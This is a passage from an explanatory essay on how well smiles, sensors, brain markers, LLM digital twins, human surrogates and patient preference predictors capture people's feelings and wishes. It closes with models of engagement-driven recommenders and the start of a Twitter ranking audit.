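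Their statistical model also shows how much smiling varies from person to person. The standard deviation between individuals was about twelve times the difference between weekends and weekdays, and women smiled more than men by about four times that difference. If smiles measured happiness equally well in everyone, the study would have found a much larger gap in happiness between women and men than between weekends and weekdays. It seems more likely that some people smile more than others at the same level of happiness. Poh and colleagues call a smile an imperfect proxy and warn that their results may not hold in cultures where people express emotion differently.

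### What a face reveals about one person

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on facial expressions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the movements people make when they feel the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. The same movements can also go with different emotions, as when someone scowls because they are concentrating.

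To judge from smiles whether a person is happy, an observer needs to know how often that person smiles when happy and how often when not. Suppose someone is happy half the time, and smiles in 30 per cent of their happy moments and 10 per cent of the others. A smile raises the chance that they are happy from 50 to 75 per cent, but the absence of a smile lowers it only to 44 per cent. If politeness made them smile just as often when they were not happy, the chance would stay at 50 per cent whether they smiled or not.

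Combining many signals might compensate for the weaknesses of each. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected phone and wristband data from 282 students at a Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and 53,139 reports of how the students felt at the time. They sent each student 15 prompts a day in the first year and 10 in the last, and students answered about seven a day in each year. They trained models to predict from the sensor data whether a report would be high or low.

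Each model's score is the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen high moment above a randomly chosen low one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| What the best models had to predict | Average score | Score for stress |
|---|---|---|
| Later reports from people in the training data | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Reports from new people in the same year | 0.568 | 0.554 |
| Reports from a different year's study | 0.542 | 0.525 |

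The averages cover how stressed, excited and disturbed people felt, and how pleasant or unpleasant their feelings were. Even with a person's own earlier data, the best models were only moderately better than guessing, and they lost part of that advantage with new people. The fall in the last row could have several causes, because the years differed in participants, devices and procedure. The models had no access to a person's earlier answers, so a system that sometimes asked people how they felt might do better, though part of its success would then come from asking.

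### Choosing a signal from the brain

Doctors who treat severe depression with deep brain stimulation would benefit from a measure that does not depend on conversation. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver small electrical pulses, and doctors adjust the voltage over months. A bad week could be the start of a relapse, which calls for more stimulation, or a reaction to an argument at home, which doesn't. A device that recorded a reliable marker of depression could help doctors tell which it is. In a closed-loop system, the device adjusts the stimulation automatically in response to the marker.

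Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, built such a system for one patient. According to *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, the trial's design begins with ten temporary electrodes and ten days of monitoring in hospital. Researchers look for a place where stimulation relieves symptoms and for brain activity that distinguishes bad periods from better ones. They then replace the temporary electrodes with a permanent device that can both record and stimulate.

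In this patient, fast electrical activity called gamma, in the amygdala on both sides of the brain, indicated severe symptoms. According to *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, later recordings from the permanent device identified severe symptoms with 87 per cent accuracy. Gamma activity accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the patient's score on the Hamilton scale, which clinicians fill in after an interview about symptoms. The patient improved quickly and stayed better, but with only one patient, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from using gamma activity to time the stimulation.

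Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, looked for a marker that would work across patients. They treated ten people for 24 weeks. Nine improved by at least half on the Hamilton scale, and seven no longer met its threshold for depression. Six of the ten provided usable brain recordings, and five of those six had recovered in the usual way. For these five, the researchers labelled the first four weeks "sick" and the last four "stable response", and trained a neural network to tell the recordings apart. When tested on each patient after training on the others, the network scored 0.87 on the measure that *EmoPhone* used. The researchers then reduced the differences it had found to one number. The states inferred from this number and from the Hamilton score matched in over 90 per cent of weeks.

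If the first weeks are labelled sick and the last weeks well, anything that changes over six months in a brain with new electrodes would separate the two periods, even if it had nothing to do with mood. The sixth patient's results are some evidence that the marker tracked more than the passing of time. This patient started the period well and then relapsed, so a marker that tracked only time would have moved from sick to well. The marker instead moved from well to sick, about five weeks before the Hamilton score did.

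In another patient, the marker indicated recovery well before the score did. The researchers checked the scale's individual items and found that the patient had become more anxious, while the core symptoms of depression had not changed. The psychiatrist's notes were consistent with this. The researchers needed later scores in one case and other parts of the interview in the other to conclude that the marker was informative both times it disagreed with the score.

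The marker did not control anyone's stimulation, and one result suggests caution about using it that way. In the week after doctors raised the voltage, the marker moved towards "well", but the Hamilton scores did not change consistently. The brain may recover before the patient notices, or voltage may move the marker directly. In the second case, a device that maximised the marker could keep raising the voltage while the patient felt no better. There were only eight voltage increases, too few to tell which explanation is right.

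### Why one person's marker may not fit another

Studies of other brain regions have found less agreement between patients. Johnson, Dosenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, describe three people with depression who repeatedly reported how severe it was during nine days of brain recording. Fast activity in one region predicted severity in all three. When the model used features selected from every region, those features differed for each person.

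Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, report a study of 26 people with depression in which slow theta activity in one brain region correlated with both symptoms and passing anxiety. Anyone relying on that marker could mistake brief anxiety for a relapse. In a separate study of obsessive compulsive disorder, the markers differed among the first four patients but had a few features in common.

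Patients with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms, such as insomnia or an inability to enjoy anything, and their electrodes sit in slightly different places. The effect of stimulating a circuit can also depend on the person's condition beforehand. Fleeting and colleagues describe preliminary results suggesting that stimulating a circuit linked to depression relieved depression in severely depressed people but brought it on in people who had not been depressed. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because a search through hundreds of signals in one patient will find some that fit by luck.

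Faces differed between patients too. Alagapan and colleagues filmed the patients' weekly interviews and could tell sick periods from well ones with a score of 0.95, but only by training a separate model for each patient. They could not produce a single model that worked for all five.

The scores that these markers predict also have weaknesses. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*, note that clinicians' scales rely partly on what patients say. They describe a trial of 90 patients. While the patients did not know whether their device was on, 20 per cent of those receiving stimulation responded, compared with 17 per cent of the others. About half had responded after two years, but by then there was no comparison group. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer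 Interface* attributes such mixed results to differences between patients, who may need different targets and settings. Hope can also raise a score, and the ten patients of Alagapan and colleagues knew that they were receiving stimulation. If hope raised the scores used to train a marker, the marker could partly reflect hope.

### A patient who asked for more

Even if a marker of happiness were perfectly accurate, someone would still have to decide what level of happiness to aim for. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins describe such a decision for a German man with obsessive compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. As his doctors raised the voltage, he rated himself happier and less anxious. At the highest setting he found the happiness overwhelming, and they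 chose a lower one. He later asked them to turn it up a little so he could feel happier over the next few weeks, but they refused because the lower setting already controlled his symptoms.

The patient's ratings were evidence that a higher voltage would make him feel happier, and nobody needed a better instrument to see that. A device built to maximise his ratings would have turned the voltage up, but his doctors questioned whether more happiness would be good for him, since a very elated person may take foolish risks, and whether providing it was part of their job.

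A request for more is also weaker evidence of pleasure than it seems. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull that something exerts on an animal, from liking, the pleasure it gives. He and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the reward systems of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as much as before when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward but didn't show more signs of liking it.

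In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a patient stimulate his own brain with a button. The patient pressed it more than a thousand times in a session and protested when Heath took it away. Berridge has pointed out that the reports describe strong desire but contain little clear evidence of pleasure. Someone who keeps pressing play late at night might be in a milder version of this condition, and a log of presses would look the same if they enjoyed every video.

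Berridge's evidence about liking comes from facial movements, which Barrett's review gives reasons to distrust. His case is stronger than most because rats make these movements in response to sweet tastes, make different ones in response to bitter tastes, and make fewer of the liking movements once a taste has come to disgust them. Researchers can't vary a viewer's enjoyment of an evening as precisely as they can vary a taste.

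### Why none of these instruments can easily overrule a report

Poh and colleagues checked smiles against polls in which people said how they felt. The labels in *EmoPhone* are the students' own answers, and Singh and colleagues find that most other emotion datasets rely on self-reports or experts' labels. The brain markers predict scores from interviews. The reason to trust these instruments was that their readings matched such statements, so when a reading conflicts with what a person says, the obvious explanation is that the instrument is wrong.

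An instrument trained on reports can still correct some of the random errors in them. If a patient's answers vary at random around how they feel, a marker fitted to many weeks of answers can average out the noise and be more accurate than any one week's answer. But if the errors are systematic, for example because the patient always makes things sound worse for fear of losing treatment, the marker will reproduce them.

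People once had a similar problem with heat. They first judged it by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. We now trust a thermometer over someone who takes a hand out of iced water and says that a lukewarm bath is hot. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang explains that this became possible because scientists looked for thermometers that agreed closely with one another under many conditions, and used the readings to build theories that explained far more than people could feel.

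Measures of mood show nothing like this agreement. The best phone models barely predict a new person's answers, and brain markers often differ between patients. The marker that signalled one patient's relapse five weeks early did predict that patient's future better than the interview at the time. But the researchers could confirm the relapse only through a later interview. If a recording indicated that someone was miserable while they sincerely said, year after year, that they were content, no later report would settle which was right.

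## Comparing predictions with what people say about themselves

Researchers usually test a model of someone against that person's own answers, because no instrument yet measures mood well enough to justify rejecting what a person sincerely says. They hold some answers back, use the model to predict them, and measure how close the predictions are. The same test works for human predictors, such as a daughter who has to guess what treatment her father would want. But a predictor can score well by giving the answers most people give, even with little information about the person.

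### Digital twins built from surveys

A digital twin is a language model that receives one person's data and answers questions as that person would. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

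They scored each twin by how far it missed the person, as a share of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin misses by one-sixth of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.83. The averages over all the studies were:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
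| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given the 500 answers were almost no more accurate than twins given only facts such as age, income and religion. The gap in accuracy was 0.002, and a gap at least that large would appear 37 per cent of the time if both kinds of twin were equally accurate (p = 0.37). Both kinds were off by about a point and a half on average on a seven-point scale.

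An accuracy of 0.75 is also easier to reach than it sounds. If people's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, random guesses miss by a third on average, for an accuracy of 0.67. Guessing 0.5 for everyone, which requires no information about them, misses by a quarter on average, for an accuracy of 0.75.

Personal data improved the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers more than it improved the twins' accuracy. A correlation of 0.2 is still low, accounting for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and accuracy with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3. Twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

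A video site only needs to rank two viewers correctly to know which one would want a bedtime reminder more. To know whether the late-night viewer wants one at all, it would need to predict the level of interest accurately, and the extra data barely improved that. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave broadly similar results, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232.

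### Why twins vary less than people

The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, a pattern called under-dispersion. Suppose five viewers rate a new feature 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and their twins rate it 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Both groups average 4, but a company that asked only the twins would not learn that one viewer in five gave it the lowest possible rating.

A careful forecaster who knows little about someone will predict an answer near the average, so predictions should vary less than people's answers do. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, their squared errors are smallest when they vary only a fifth as much. But a company that uses twins in place of a survey wants to know how many people give extreme answers, and cautious predictions undercount them.

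The twins' answers were also closer to the language model's default answers than to the person's own. On average, the answers of a twin with the full data differed by 0.252 of the scale from those of its human counterpart, by 0.175 from those of a model that knew nothing about the person, and by 0.132 from those of a twin built from demographic facts. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins relied heavily on demographic stereotypes.

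Some of the errors had a consistent direction. The twins tended to give correct answers to factual questions that people get wrong, to express more trust in others, and to report less use of Netflix and TikTok. A twin of the late-night viewer might therefore understate how much that person watches at night. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, so a single accuracy figure would overstate their accuracy for everyone else.

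Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, also found that twins showed fewer biases than people. They tested six language models on 16 experiments in which people had shown well-known biases. The best model reproduced 11 of the effects, and the others between 5 and 7. In one vaccine scenario, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine, but fewer than 10 per cent of the twins refused it in each of the five models with reported figures. A twin that leaves out a person's mistakes will predict that person's behaviour poorly. Its answers might be closer to what the person would want if better informed, but we can't test that by comparing them with the person's present answers.

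### When personal data helps more

Personal data made a larger difference in a German test. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey. Each twin received up to 766 of the person's answers and predicted their answers to 183 other questions. One model was 10.8 percentage points more accurate with all the data than with no personal information, compared with a gain of 1.4 points in the American test. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers rose from 0.265 with only demographic facts to 0.504 with all the data. The highest correlation for any model was 0.590.

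Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between the two tests. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked their 183 test questions at random from the survey that supplied their data. About two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4 per cent concerned attitudes, values and personality. A person's job and rent help considerably in predicting their income. Peng and colleagues asked people to react to new material, and earlier answers may be much less useful for predicting those reactions. Predicting how a viewer will feel after a month of late nights, as a recommender might, is more like the task in Peng and colleagues' test.

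A twin's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers calculate the correlation. Suppose a twin predicts that its human counterpart will rate holidays above films and films above dental appointments. That order will be right for nearly everyone, so the correlation across one person's answers will be high even if the twin has no information about that person. A correlation across people, calculated separately for each question, instead measures whether the twins predict which people give higher ratings than others. In a set of 17 tasks, Zhang and Ma found that most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. The correlations across each person's answers were medium to large.

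### Dividing by a person's own consistency

People do not always repeat their own answers. In an earlier test of the American twins, the twins' raw accuracy was 72 per cent. The researchers also asked people the same questions twice and divided the twins' accuracy by people's accuracy in matching their own earlier answers. The result was 88 per cent, which implies that people's own accuracy was about 82 per cent.

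Park and colleagues used the same correction for agents built from interviews with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours, and the researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the agents scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, after Park and colleagues divided the raw scores by each person's consistency over two weeks. Agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The interview agents scored 0.80 on a personality questionnaire and 0.66 on economic games.

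The correction is reasonable because an agent shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict answers that the person gives almost at random. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the agent matches 68 per cent, the agent scores 0.68/0.80 = 0.85, which does not mean that it gets 85 per cent of answers right.

The score can exceed 1. Suppose someone says yes to a question on 80 per cent of occasions, independently each time. Their answers on two occasions will match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agent that always says yes will match their answer 80 per cent of the time and score 0.80/0.68 = 1.18. If the person has no view and answers by tossing a coin, any agent will match half the time, as the person does, and score 1 even though there is no preference to predict.

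The comparison with the demographic agents is more informative because both scores use the same correction, and it suggests that two hours of conversation improved the predictions. Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public and that the result is hard to judge without knowing how closely the interviews resembled the test questions. If someone had just explained their politics to an interviewer, their answer to a question about politics would be easy to predict.

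### Low error without a model of the individual

One way to check whether a digital twin uses someone's data is to remove the data and see whether its predictions get worse. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked four models to complete a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users. One of the models, Gemma, predicted people's openness to experience no better with their posts than without them. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average error was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without. Drawing scores at random from a large population gave an average error of 0.68, so a model can beat random guessing without using anything the person wrote.

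GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50 for openness when it read the posts. Splitting the users by their real scores shows where the errors fell:

| Users' real openness scores | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

A model that guessed that almost everyone was quite open would produce a pattern like this, because the median user scored 4.25 out of 5 for openness. It would do well on average but badly for the people who differed most from the rest. Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that low average error is not in itself evidence that a model represents an individual.

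The posts did help in some cases. Llama's average error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, although its error without posts was unusually large. The four models were old by 2026, and the users had written fewer than 900 words each on average. Newer models with more text might do better, but to show that the text helped, researchers would still need to check that accuracy drops without it.

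### Relatives who decide for patients

Doctors have long relied on human predictors. When a patient cannot decide about treatment, a surrogate, usually a close relative, is legally expected in most American states to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by asking competent patients about hypothetical scenarios and having their surrogates predict the answers. In one scenario, someone has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops.

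*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

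Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and not otherwise. In the scenarios where they could make the comparison, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than surrogates' overall accuracy of 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

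The rule makes the same prediction for every patient in a scenario, like a twin with no personal data, yet people who had known the patient for decades predicted no more accurately. Surrogates may still know something about the individual that the rule misses. A wife might recognise that her husband is unusual in wanting treatment in a coma, but misjudge an easy case that the rule gets right. A tool that combined the rule with surrogates' judgments could be more accurate than either if they made mistakes about different patients.

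### How 96 per cent agreement can mean little

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients and their surrogates in an American emergency department. The researchers asked the patients, none of whom had come in with a stroke, to imagine having one. In the first scenario, the patients chose between a drug that dissolves blood clots and no treatment. The surrogates answered the same question separately.

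| | Patient wants the drug | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chooses the drug | 95.5% | 2% |
| Surrogate does not | 2% | 0.5% |

Patients and surrogates agreed in 96 per cent of pairs. Both chose the drug in 95.5 per cent and both declined it in 0.5 per cent. But 97.5 per cent of each group chose the drug, so if the researchers had paired them at random, they would still have agreed in about 95.1 per cent of pairs (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025).

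Cohen's kappa discounts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or 0.18 before rounding the chance figure.

A surrogate who always said yes would have agreed with 97.5 per cent of patients, more than the real surrogates did. But they would have a kappa of 0 and would never identify a patient who wanted to refuse. Five patients in the study refused the drug, and the surrogates of four of them chose it.

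Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa understates agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They also report a measure called AC1, which attributes much less of the agreement to chance and is 0.96 here. The 96 per cent agreement and the AC1 show that doctors who followed surrogates in this situation would rarely go against a patient's stated choice. Kappa is more relevant to whether surrogates can recognise the rare patient who disagrees with the majority, but with only five refusals, the study provides little evidence of how well they do so.

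Choices were more evenly split in the last scenario, where about half of the surrogates and slightly more of the patients agreed to join a research trial that would assign more people to whichever treatment was doing better. Patients and surrogates made the same choice in only 49 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of −0.02. The surrogates' certainty that the patient had made the same choice fell much less than their accuracy, from 8.4 out of 10 for the clot-dissolving drug to 7.5 for the trial.

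### Predicting a patient's wishes from personal data

The success of the simple rule encouraged researchers to propose better predictors. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes two designs. Annette Rid and David Wendler, who proposed the original patient preference predictor in 2014, wanted to base its estimates on a large survey of the treatments people would choose.

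Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, often called the P4. Engineers would further train a general language model on the patient's emails, posts and medical records. They could also add answers the patient gave to hypothetical choices before the illness. A doctor or relative would then ask the model about a treatment and use its answer as one piece of evidence. The proposal was made partly to address the objection that predictions based on demographic facts leave out the patient's own reasons.

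Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version is unnecessary if the patient has written about the kind of treatment in question and unhelpful if she has not. Suppose a patient once wrote to her sister, after visiting a friend in intensive care, that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Her family could read that message themselves, see when and why she wrote it, and judge whether she meant it. A model trained on the message might give the right answer, but it would lose these details. If she had written only about football and recipes, the model would still answer, perhaps in her style, but it would have to rely on patterns from other people's writing. That could mislead a family who thought the answer came from her.

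Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the statements mean.

The dilemma is weaker when the evidence consists of many small clues. Suppose that someone who would refuse treatment is 1.3 times as likely to make a certain kind of remark as someone who would accept it. If the two choices start out equally likely, one such remark raises the probability of refusal to only 57 per cent. Ten independent remarks raise it to 93 per cent, because the odds become 1.3¹⁰, or about 14 to 1. A relative reading the remarks one by one might dismiss them all. The German twins improved as they were given hundreds of answers to other questions, which suggests that models can sometimes combine clues like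 these.

Nobody knows how strong such clues are in ordinary messages, and one person's remarks are rarely independent. Marchegiani also replies that even an accurate prediction would not rest on values the patient had expressed, because the link between the remarks and the choice would come from other people's behaviour. Anyone who thinks that respect for patients requires deciding for the patients' own reasons has to take this reply seriously, though someone who cares only about getting the patient's choice right can ignore it.

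In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal against earlier critics. They accept that rewording a question can change a language model's answer, but point out that the same is true of people. They see no reason in principle why engineers could not solve the technical problems, and say experiments will have to determine how accurate the tool can be. Even a moderately accurate prediction might comfort relatives who fear making the wrong choice alone.

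They cite the interview agents as evidence that language models can infer preferences. Marchegiani objects that those agents had the whole interview in the prompt, whereas a P4 would learn from years of messages through further training, which would probably work less well. She treats 84 per cent as the agents' accuracy, but that figure appears to be their accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. The agents would then have matched fewer than 84 per cent of answers, which strengthens her objection.

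### Whether anyone has tested such a tool on patients

Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed or formally tested their own detailed prototype. They cite an early prototype by other researchers, who reported in *NEJM AI* that its average accuracy was up to 70.6 per cent. Its developers describe this as at least as good as typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Funer and Hempeler likewise describe the field as at the stage of first feasibility studies.

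A comparison between a model and surrogates is weak unless both predict the same people's answers to the same questions. Surrogates scored 68 per cent across the whole review and 78 per cent in its easier scenarios, so the choice of questions can affect the score more than whether a model or a relative makes the prediction. A fair test would also include the simple rule of predicting the majority's answer for everyone.

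When a patient has already lost capacity, nobody can check the prediction at the time. According to Earp and colleagues, the patient may have left no record of what they wanted, and may die or never recover enough to say. Those who do recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest testing predictors against competent people's answers to hypothetical scenarios, as studies of surrogates do with surrogates' predictions. They would also include people close to losing capacity, and compare the predictions with what these people say shortly before losing it and, where possible, after recovering.

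Another suggestion is to let people see the predictions while they can still correct them. The tool could draft an advance directive, a document setting out someone's wishes for future treatment, and the person could edit and approve it. The result would be the person's own decision. This approach would not help patients who had never used the tool, and some people might approve a draft just because it sounded like them.

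### Answers about a life the person has not lived

A predictor that matched someone's answers perfectly could still be wrong later if their preferences changed. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research suggesting that only 70 per cent of patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable over time, even among patients with advance directives. If someone's directive is five years old, a relative who disagrees with it may have noticed a real change. But such changes do not explain the errors in the surrogate studies, which compared answers from about the same time.

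Hypothetical questions add another problem, because people often forecast their own feelings badly. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, warn that training or testing a predictor on such forecasts risks circularity, because the model learns people's mistakes and a test against more forecasts will not reveal them. They describe Hannah Jones, a British girl who became known in 2008 for refusing a heart transplant. She later accepted one, and at 18 said she was glad she had. A model could have predicted her refusal correctly without predicting how she would later feel about the transplant. If she had kept refusing and died, nobody could have asked her whether she regretted it.

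People who live with a feared condition are the ones who can say what it is like. Locked-in syndrome, caused by damage to the brainstem, leaves someone conscious but almost completely paralysed. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that in Bruno and colleagues' 2011 survey of 65 people with the condition, 72 per cent said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) says that patients' quality of life is generally better than relatives and caregivers assume.

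The 72 per cent figure covers only people who had survived, could communicate and chose to answer. It leaves out people who had died after refusing treatment and people who were too ill or too unhappy to take part. If another 65 people had declined to answer and all of them were unhappy, the real share would have been 36 per cent. A later study followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013 and found that nearly three-quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, but it too included only people who lived long enough to answer twice.

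In the 2011 survey, 58 per cent also said they would not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and 7 per cent wanted euthanasia. If these percentages cover the same people as the 72 per cent, at least 30 per cent of respondents were happy and did not want to be revived. Even a perfect prediction of their happiness would not show which treatment they wanted.

Correctly predicting someone's treatment choice would also not reveal how they felt. Two healthy people might both say that they would refuse a ventilator if they became locked in, one because she expects to be miserable and the other because he does not want his family to spend years caring for him. A predictor that predicted both refusals would score 100 per cent, but the score would not show that hearing from the locked-in patients who say they are happy might change her answer and not his.

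## Trials and records of systems trained on clicks and approval

A wrong prediction about someone does little harm until a system acts on it. Social media and video sites act on predictions of clicks and viewing time whenever someone opens them, and chatbot companies train their models partly on what users and raters approve of. Researchers have begun to study how these systems affect people. The most useful studies measure both what people approved of and some closer measure of whether they benefited.

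### When longer sessions mean less welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues, who described the party guest and the bowl of crisps, also worked out when longer sessions are bad for a user with an impulsive self and a planning self. Their model describes a site's content with three numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the planning self while that self still wants to watch.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the planning self wants another.
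- p, which they call moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W, such as sleep. The average number of items in a session is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the user's average welfare, as the planning self judges it, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first part covers the items the planning self wanted and the second covers the items the user watched after that. A user who expects negative welfare stays away from the site.

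Suppose the late-night viewer wants five videos on average (q = 0.8). Each is worth 2, and the sleep it displaces is worth 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Average number of videos | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the viewer stays away) | 0 |

If a site made its videos steadily harder to stop watching, a viewer's sessions would double in length, and then the viewer would suddenly quit the site. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this viewer to people who announce they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

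The site could also lengthen sessions by finding videos that the planning self keeps wanting. If q rises to 0.9 and p stays at 0, the viewer again watches ten videos on average, but welfare is 10 instead of 0.

Videos that make people want to watch more may also be better videos. If v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to p, the viewer's welfare rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. Welfare then falls as p increases further, and the viewer quits a little before p reaches 0.9.

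Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises viewing is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second problem can arise even if the user has no impulsive self. Someone who wants to mend a tap could watch two clear videos worth 4 each, for a welfare of 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, or five padded ones worth 1.8 each, for 5 × (1.8 − 1) = 4. A site that maximised viewing would offer the padded ones. Viewing is a good target if nothing on the site is very moreish and everything has about the same value.

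A site cannot observe p, q or v directly, but it can survey people after their sessions. Beyond a certain length, longer sessions leave users better off if q is greater than p, because they wanted most of what they watched, and worse off if p is greater than q. The site could also ask how long people had meant to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making it the new target to minimize regretted viewing, since someone who never visits has nothing to regret. The surveys also have to capture the planning self's opinion, which a high rating given at one in the morning may not reflect.

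Engagement can mislead a site even when its users are never impulsive. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option they value most, allowing for some random variation in taste. The site shows two items at a time. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, while niche items delight a few users and put off the rest. When both items are popular, users pick one 84 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item that the user dislikes lowers this to 76 per cent. Showing a niche item to a user who loves it can raise the 84 per cent by at most 16 percentage points, because a click counts the same however much the user enjoys the item. When such users are rare enough, a site that maximises engagement never shows a niche item.

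Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that shows niche items to new users and stops if they seem uninterested. For a site that gives each period 99 per cent of the weight of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises average utility by 53 per cent. Almost all of that gain goes to the few users who love niche items. If they are one user in a hundred, a niche item in the model is worth 99 to them, compared with 1 for a popular item. The large average gain depends on these assumed values, which would be hard to confirm with a survey of happiness.

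### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Neither model shows how often engagement and welfare diverge on a real site. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what those people said they wanted. The data were collected in February 2023, before the site became X, so the figures describe a past ranking system. At about that time, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or staying on it for at least two minutes.

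The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar posts on Twitter. The most recent posts reflect people's own choices about whom to follow, so comparing the two sets shows what the ranking added to those choices.

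| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in the posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
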